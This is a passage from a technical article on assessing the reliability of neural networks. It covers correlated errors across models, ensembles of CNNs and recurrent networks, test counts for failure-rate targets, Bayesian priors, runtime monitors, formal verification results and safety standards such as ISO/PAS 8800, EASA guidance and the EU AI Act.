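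Combining models that make different errors can improve accuracy. ResNet-50 was 76.5 percent accurate, and ALIGN, a model trained with a different objective and different data, was 75.5 percent accurate. Together they reached 83.4 percent. Since ALIGN was the weaker model, the gain of almost seven points over ResNet-50 must have come from the differences between their errors.

### Shared errors in language models

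Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

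In the larger set, sharing a base architecture raised this agreement by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. "Architecture" is used more narrowly here than elsewhere, so two different transformer designs count as different architectures. Models that shared neither still agreed about 40 percent of the time, so most of the overlap has some other source. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

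More accurate models had more similar errors. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend isn't just due to better models failing only on the hardest questions. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that switching from a transformer to Mamba, the state-space model, may not be enough to make errors more varied.

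### Combining CNNs with recurrent networks

No one seems to have published a kappa, or a similar figure, for a CNN and an LSTM or GRU on ordinary inputs. CORnet-S is the closest case, but it is partly convolutional. The attack experiments described earlier show that text altered to fool an LSTM often fails to fool a CNN, but they don't measure how often both fail on unaltered text.

The most direct comparison comes from speech recognition. Geras, Mohamed and colleagues (2015) trained CNNs and LSTMs on the same 309 hours of telephone calls for *Blending LSTMs into CNNs*. Every network received the same half-second window of sound, so the LSTMs had no advantage in how far back they could look. The researchers report that a CNN's errors resembled those of other CNNs more than those of LSTMs, and vice versa, but they don't say by how much. They also averaged the predictions of several networks:

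| Networks | Wrong sound labels, % | Word error rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| One CNN | 35.5 | 14.1 |
| One LSTM (the best) | 34.2 | 14.4 |
| Three CNNs | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Three LSTMs | 32.0 | 13.7 |
| Two LSTMs and one CNN | 31.6 | 13.2 |

The mixed group did best on both measures. The CNN was worse than the LSTMs at labeling short slices of sound, but replacing one LSTM with it reduced the group's labeling errors. That improvement can't have come from adding a stronger model, so it is good evidence that the two families' errors complement each other on this task. However, the mixed group's word error rate was only half a percentage point lower than that of three LSTMs, and the study gives no margin of error for the difference.

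Combining networks from the same family can also bring this benefit. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) combined four recurrent networks that differed in one training setting, and concluded that varying such settings is an effective way to obtain complementary systems.

Even when networks make different errors, a system that combines them still has to determine which one is right. *Residual Convolutional CTC Networks for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017) gives an example in which a CNN, an LSTM and a hybrid transcribed the phrase "contacts still inside Owens Corning help too". At least one network got each word right, but two of the three wrote "contact", two wrote "owns" and two wrote "helped", so a majority vote on each word would have gotten those three words wrong. A better method would also weigh each network's confidence.

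In text classification, adding a recurrent network to a CNN has helped much less than adding a large pretrained transformer. Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021) tested such pairs in *SEPP*, which presents a defense against altered text. The table shows accuracy on unaltered text. The BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads in both directions. The five classifiers in the last row include two more transformers, BERT and XLNet.

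| Classifier | IMDB film reviews, % | AG News topics, % |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| BiLSTM | 87.0 | 92.2 |
| RoBERTa | 96.5 | – |
| CNN and BiLSTM | 87.3 | 92.2 |
| CNN and RoBERTa | 97.0 | 95.4 |
| Majority vote of all five | 96.0 | 96.3 |

On film reviews, adding RoBERTa to the CNN raised accuracy by 8.1 points. But RoBERTa alone was 7.6 points better than the CNN, so at most half a point came from combining them, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The CNN and BiLSTM together scored lower than the CNN alone. On news topics, that pair only matched the BiLSTM alone.

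This doesn't prove that a CNN and a BiLSTM fail on the same reviews. Nguyen-Son and colleagues combined each pair with a small network trained to detect when a classifier has been fooled, and that network may have relied on the wrong classifier. Simple averaging, as in the speech experiment, might have done better.

The vote of all five classifiers on film reviews was also less accurate than RoBERTa alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a larger loss from voting. A majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and could outvote the others.

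Choosing the networks whose errors overlap least doesn't solve this either. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) found that a high kappa helps rule out bad combinations, but combinations with a low kappa were not always the most accurate. A weak network can lower kappa just by making many mistakes that the others don't.

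## Using architecture in a reliability assessment

Engineers and regulators assessing a system usually know what kind of network it contains. This can help them decide what to test, when to retrain, which hardware to protect and whether to look for a mathematical proof, but they can't determine from it how often the system will fail.

### Why the family can't replace testing

Suppose a company must choose between a CNN and an LSTM for classifying sensor recordings. The CNN fails on 1 percent of short recordings and 10 percent of long ones, while the LSTM fails on 2 percent of short recordings and 4 percent of long ones. These are the same invented rates as in the earlier example of day and night images, and the better choice again depends on the operational profile.

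If s is the share of long recordings, the two networks fail equally often when

0.01 + 0.09s = 0.02 + 0.02s,

which gives s = 1/7, or about 14 percent. The company should choose the CNN if fewer recordings than that are long, and the LSTM if more are. The decision depends on four failure rates and one share, and the words "CNN" and "LSTM" don't supply any of them. Theory suggests that a CNN with a short window will struggle on long recordings, but not whether it will fail on 3 percent of them or 30.

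### How many tests a target requires

An assessor often has to show only that one network meets a target. If the network fails on a share p of inputs, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests drawn from the operational profile. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the assessor can therefore give 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, a result known as the rule of three.

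Showing that a network's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests if it never fails, or about 47,000 if it fails once. The strictest level in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sets that failure rate as the limit for equipment that rarely has to act.

A network is likely to pass only if its true failure rate is well below the limit. At 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, its chance is 74 percent.

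The tests must also be independent. For the airport sign detector described earlier, twelve similar images of one sign are closer to one test than to twelve. Showing that the detector misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 would take about 15,000 signs without a miss, while telling a miss rate of 2 in 10,000 from 3 in 10,000 takes 390,000 signs per network. It can therefore be much easier to show that a network is good enough than to show that it is better than another.

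### The Reliability Assessment Model

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to learn more from each recorded input by also testing the inputs around it. Their Reliability Assessment Model extends the method described earlier that divides the input space into cells. They demonstrate it on points in a square, each with one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The model has four steps:

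1. Divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers made the cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often an input falls into each cell. The researchers placed a smooth bump over every recorded point, added up the bumps, and multiplied the height at the cell's center by the cell's area.
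3. Estimate the chance of failure in each cell by giving the network random points from it. The correct label comes from the recorded points in the cell. If there are none, the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct. As in the earlier method, a cell with conflicting labels counts as a certain failure.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results. This is the formula F = Σ pₖqₖ from the start, with one term per cell. The uncertainties in both estimates also go into an upper bound on F.

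In the example, F was 0.49 percent, compared with 0.30 percent for a plain average over the cells that ignores how often inputs fall into each one. F is higher because the network made most of its mistakes near the border between the two labels, where inputs were also common.

Yet the same network misclassified 1.8 percent of ordinary test points, almost four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low average over the cells as a sign that the network is robust, but the average may also be low because of how the method treats empty cells. It assumes that the network's majority answer in an empty cell is correct, so if the network is wrong almost everywhere in that cell, the method counts the cell as almost free of failures. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a network has regions of very poor performance, and suggest paying people to label such cells.

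The published upper bound of 0.4899 percent follows from the paper's formula only if the number listed as the variance is actually the standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.9 percent.

Images have far too many possible cells to test because even a 256-by-256-pixel color image contains 196,608 numbers. For an underwater robot's camera, Dong and colleagues used another neural network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the operational profile in that smaller space. They then tested a random sample of cells around reconstructed images and calculated a weighted average.

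They also used the method to compare ways of training networks. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate for the underwater robot. For a wheeled robot that recognizes traffic signs, adversarial training reduced average precision on ordinary images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

The method is model-agnostic because none of its four steps uses the classifier's architecture family as an input. Given the same recordings, an assessor would use the same cells and weights for a CNN and an LSTM, and would only have to measure the failures in each cell separately for each network.

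### Architecture as prior evidence

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to count knowledge of the architecture as evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, a statement of how likely different failure rates seem before testing, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors could defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of one. For example, the assessor might state a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the most cautious conclusion. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most b, which is larger than ε. The worst case is that the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and just above b otherwise, because the tests then have the most trouble separating acceptable networks from unacceptable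 ones. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the network meets the target is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The table shows how many failure-free tests it takes to reach 95 percent confidence when b is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
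| 55% | 30,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

If the assessor has some evidence that CNNs do well on this kind of task and raises the starting confidence from 50 to 55 percent, the assessment needs about 2,200 fewer tests, or 7 percent of the total. A starting confidence of 90 percent would save three quarters of the tests, but justifying it would take failure records from many similar CNNs in similar use, nearly all with failure rates below 1 in 100,000. The incident databases contain no such records. Benchmark scores can't replace them, partly because networks within one family often differ as much as the families do.

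An unjustified prior is also dangerous. By the rule of three, 8,300 failure-free tests alone support an upper bound of only about 1 in 2,800 on the probability of failure. Any stronger claim would depend partly on the assessor's opinion of CNNs.

Dong and colleagues note that the prior knowledge these methods need is hard to gather for machine learning. They propose using results from their own model as prior evidence when assessing a whole system. This evidence comes from the network itself, so it is more relevant than the record of other networks with similar architectures.

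### Choosing which failures to test for

Knowing the architecture is more useful for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. The table lists tests based on the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

| Design | Test to add | Weakness it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| TCN | Sequences in which the deciding event falls just inside or just outside the window | The network can't use anything before the window |
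| Simple RNN, LSTM or GRU | Runs as long as the longest expected in use | The hidden state may become unstable or lose track |
| Simple RNN, LSTM or GRU | One corrupted reading followed by normal ones | The error may stay in the hidden state |
| CNN for images | The same scene moved by a few pixels | Shrinking the image between layers can change the answer |
| Transformer | Inputs longer than those in training | A rule learned on short inputs may break down |

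Results from tests like these can't be used directly as a failure rate, because the test inputs don't follow the operational profile. Suppose an assessor deliberately picks 100 very long recordings and an LSTM fails on 30 of them. If one in 500 recordings in actual use is that long, failures on such recordings add 0.06 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

The National Academies recommend a similar separation. Developers would divide the system's intended conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a crosswalk in rain, and measure the error rate in each. A separate team would collect the test data. Knowing the architecture can help developers identify scenarios that they would not find from a description of the environment alone. For example, running for an hour without a reset could affect a recurrent network's error rate, but a road engineer would have no reason to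 list it as a scenario.

### Setting retraining intervals

If a network's failure rate rises steadily as the world changes, the longest safe interval between retrainings is

(limit − starting rate) / increase per month.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 3 percent. Network A starts at 1.5 percent and gets worse by 0.15 percentage points a month, so it reaches the limit after 10 months. Network B starts at 2 percent and gets worse by 0.05 points a month, so it reaches the limit after 20 months. A has the lower failure rate for the first five months, so a company that retrains every quarter should prefer A even though it gets worse faster.

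The architecture family gives at most a first guess at the monthly increase in failures, because the ranking of CNNs and recurrent networks in the drift study depended on the task and the training cutoff. An assessor can measure the increase by training on older data from the same system and testing on later data. In practice, performance rarely declines at a steady rate, so someone also has to watch for sudden changes.

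Software monitors that try to recognize a network's wrong predictions while it is running can help between retrainings, although some are tied to particular architectures. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) studied three of these tools. One of them, DeepInfer, works backward from an acceptable output to conditions the input should meet, and its usefulness depends partly on the network's architecture. Another, SelfChecker, compares the network's final answer with answers inferred from its earlier layers. In its developers' tests on images, it raised an alarm for about 61 percent of wrong predictions and 2 percent of correct ones.

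At those rates, a network that fails on 1 percent of inputs would make 100 mistakes in 10,000 predictions. SelfChecker would catch 61 of them and raise about 200 false alarms. Pinconschi and colleagues had trouble reproducing the published results for SelfChecker and DeepInfer even with the original data and models, and more trouble running the tools on other data or models. An assessor should therefore test a monitor on the actual network before relying on it.

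### Planning hardware protection

Architecture also helps engineers decide where to look for or limit damage from flipped bits. In a CNN with ReLU, which doesn't limit large positive errors, they can restrict each layer's output to its normal range. In a recurrent network, they can check the hidden state for impossible values or reset it when it's safe to do so.

Assessors need to run fault tests on the trained network to decide how much protection is enough, because network size and number format often mattered more than architecture family in the fault experiments.

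### What can be proved about each family

An assessor can't test every possible input. In formal verification, a program instead tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a region. The requirement might be that changing each pixel of a photo by up to 1/255 of the brightness range never changes the predicted class.

Many verification programs pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values. The resulting range always contains every possible output, but it may be much too wide. *DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 5x lies between −5 and 5, and 4x between −4 and 4. Subtracting the second range from the first gives −9 to 9, although 5x − 4x equals x, which lies between −1 and 1. Programs get narrower ranges by keeping formulas in x for as long as possible.

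This is easier for networks with ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces. If the program can't determine which piece applies, it can split the problem into two cases and treat each exactly, though the number of cases can double with each unit left undetermined. An LSTM multiplies curved functions, so no finite number of straight pieces reproduces it exactly.

In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) presented what they describe as the first method that gives robustness guarantees for simple RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. It encloses each curved function between straight lines or flat planes and works backward from the output through every time step. This gives a size of input change below which no attack can alter the classification. The method can also calculate this limit for changes to a single step, such as one word in a sentence.

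The error from the gaps between the curves and the planes compounds with each step. If each step made the calculated range 20 percent too wide, the range would be about 38 times too wide after 20 steps. A TCN may have an advantage because it needs far fewer layers than an RNN needs steps, but none of these studies compared the two designs directly.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested a related kind of proof on recurrent networks and on feed-forward networks, which have no recurrence. They rounded a trained network's weights from 32 to 16 bits and tried to prove that the rounding would not change the outputs by more than a set amount for any input in a region. The networks recognized either handwritten digits or people's activities from a phone's motion sensors.

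| Network | Task | Largest allowed change | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | digits | 1 | 600 of 600 |
| Feed-forward | activities | 2 | 591 of 600 |
| Simple RNN | digits | 1 | 502 of 600 |
| Simple RNN | activities | 2 | 598 of 600 |
| LSTM | activities | 0.1 | 600 of 600 |
| LSTM | digits | – | none |

The LSTMs' perfect score on activities came from sequences of only 3 or 11 steps. On digits, the ranges became too loose after two steps. The feed-forward networks were also larger, with up to 1,024 units per layer, while the recurrent networks had at most 128 units. The advantage of the feed-forward networks is therefore, if anything, greater than the table shows.

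Proofs for LSTMs also took longer. The study lists average times of three to ten hours per LSTM problem but set a limit of 30 minutes, so these figures are probably totals for 100 problems. If so, a proof took about 155 seconds for an LSTM with 32 units and three steps, and 28 seconds for a simple RNN of the same size.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues could give tight results only for recurrent networks with one layer and up to 20 steps. A heart monitor that takes 250 readings a second produces 20 readings in 0.08 seconds.

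These results are from 2020, and the main annual competition for verification programs doesn't show how much has changed since then for recurrent networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven teams and also 25 sets. The 2026 problems involve fully connected networks, CNNs and a few transformers, but no recurrent networks.

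α,β-CROWN, the program that won in 2026, uses a library that supports recurrent networks, according to its developers. The competition did not test how well it supports them. One set of the competition's problems, from the aerospace company Collins, involves networks that use a series of sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Collins supplied three CNNs for this task, although an LSTM could also do it.

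Transformers are also hard to verify. The α,β-CROWN team contributed two vision transformers to the competition but had to shrink them to two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and these networks classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The largest network in the competition was a CNN with 138 million weights, but some of its verification problems allowed changes to only a single pixel.

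Proofs cover more situations when a network has few inputs. One long-standing set of verification problems uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs, such as the position and speed of another aircraft, so a proof can cover a whole range of flight situations. A proof about an image network usually covers only tiny changes to one picture.

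Dong and colleagues suggest using such proofs in their cell method. The proved region is usually smaller than the cell, and a cautious assessor would count every point in the rest of the cell as a failure. With many input dimensions, the proved region can be a very small part of the cell. In 100 dimensions, a region nine tenths as wide as the cell in each dimension fills only about 0.003 percent of its volume.

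A proof also depends on how the computer does arithmetic. Verification methods often assume exact numbers, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for cases so close that rounding could change the answer. A proof about the stored weights also does not cover a bit that flips later.

### What standards and laws require

As of late 2026, the main standards and laws call for developers to describe and justify their model's architecture. None of those discussed below sets different failure targets for CNNs and RNNs.

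ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for road vehicles, calls for a safety argument backed by evidence. The choice of architecture is one design measure that can support that argument, alongside data, testing and monitoring in use.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, applies to many industries and comes closest to ranking AI technologies. It puts a technology in Class I if developers can apply existing functional safety standards to it, in Class II if they can make up for the gaps with other methods, and in Class III if they can do neither. The classes don't correspond to families of networks, so a small network with fixed weights and a few inputs could be in a different class from a huge one with the same basic design. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn this guidance into requirements.

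The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes into more detail in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. EASA expects applicants to describe the model's architecture, set out requirements for choosing the model family, and give numerical limits on how much worse the network may do on new data than on its training data. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

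In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance recommending that makers of AI-enabled medical devices describe each model, including its architecture, and report its performance. Under separate guidance, the FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes before they are made. The plan could cover regular retraining, but replacing a CNN with an LSTM would be a much larger change to justify.

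Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists what providers of high-risk systems must include in their technical documentation, such as the general logic of the algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and test reports. The annex also requires a description of the "system architecture", meaning how the software components fit together. The type of neural network would come under the design choices instead. Annex XI, which covers general-purpose AI models, explicitly requires the architecture and the number of parameters.

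The National Academies put more weight on data than on architecture. They think developers should specify a machine learning component by the amount and variety of its training data. They also point out that good or bad performance could come from the architecture, the training method or the data, and that it is hard to tell which. They conclude that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. They propose redesigning components to keep a verified level of accuracy in all intended conditions, but don't recommend a particular architecture family.

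### Whether to prefer networks that are easier to verify

Some engineers would choose a simpler or more verifiable design from the start, such as a feed-forward network with ReLU activations instead of an LSTM. If nobody can analyze the design, the assessor has to rely on tests alone, and it may never be possible to run enough of them to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

The main objection is that a network can be easy to verify and still fail often. Suppose a simple network fails on 3 percent of ordinary inputs and a complex one on 1 percent. Proving that tiny pixel changes never alter the simple network's answers would not lower its failure rate, since wrong answers can also be stable. Small pixel changes also poorly represent real changes such as rain or fog, which the National Academies consider more relevant for most applications. They describe verification methods as orders of magnitude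 behind the best vision networks.

The strength of this objection depends on the task. For a controller with five inputs, a proof can cover most of what matters and may be worth some loss of average performance. For a camera that has to recognize pedestrians, accuracy on representative images should come first, and ease of verification is a good way to choose between two networks that both meet the accuracy target.

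Developers can also use both kinds of network. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involves small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognize when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers who contributed these problems suggest using verified networks like these to screen the inputs of larger language models. But the proof covers only the small network. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and if it represents a sentence badly, the verified network can give the wrong answer even though the proof still holds.
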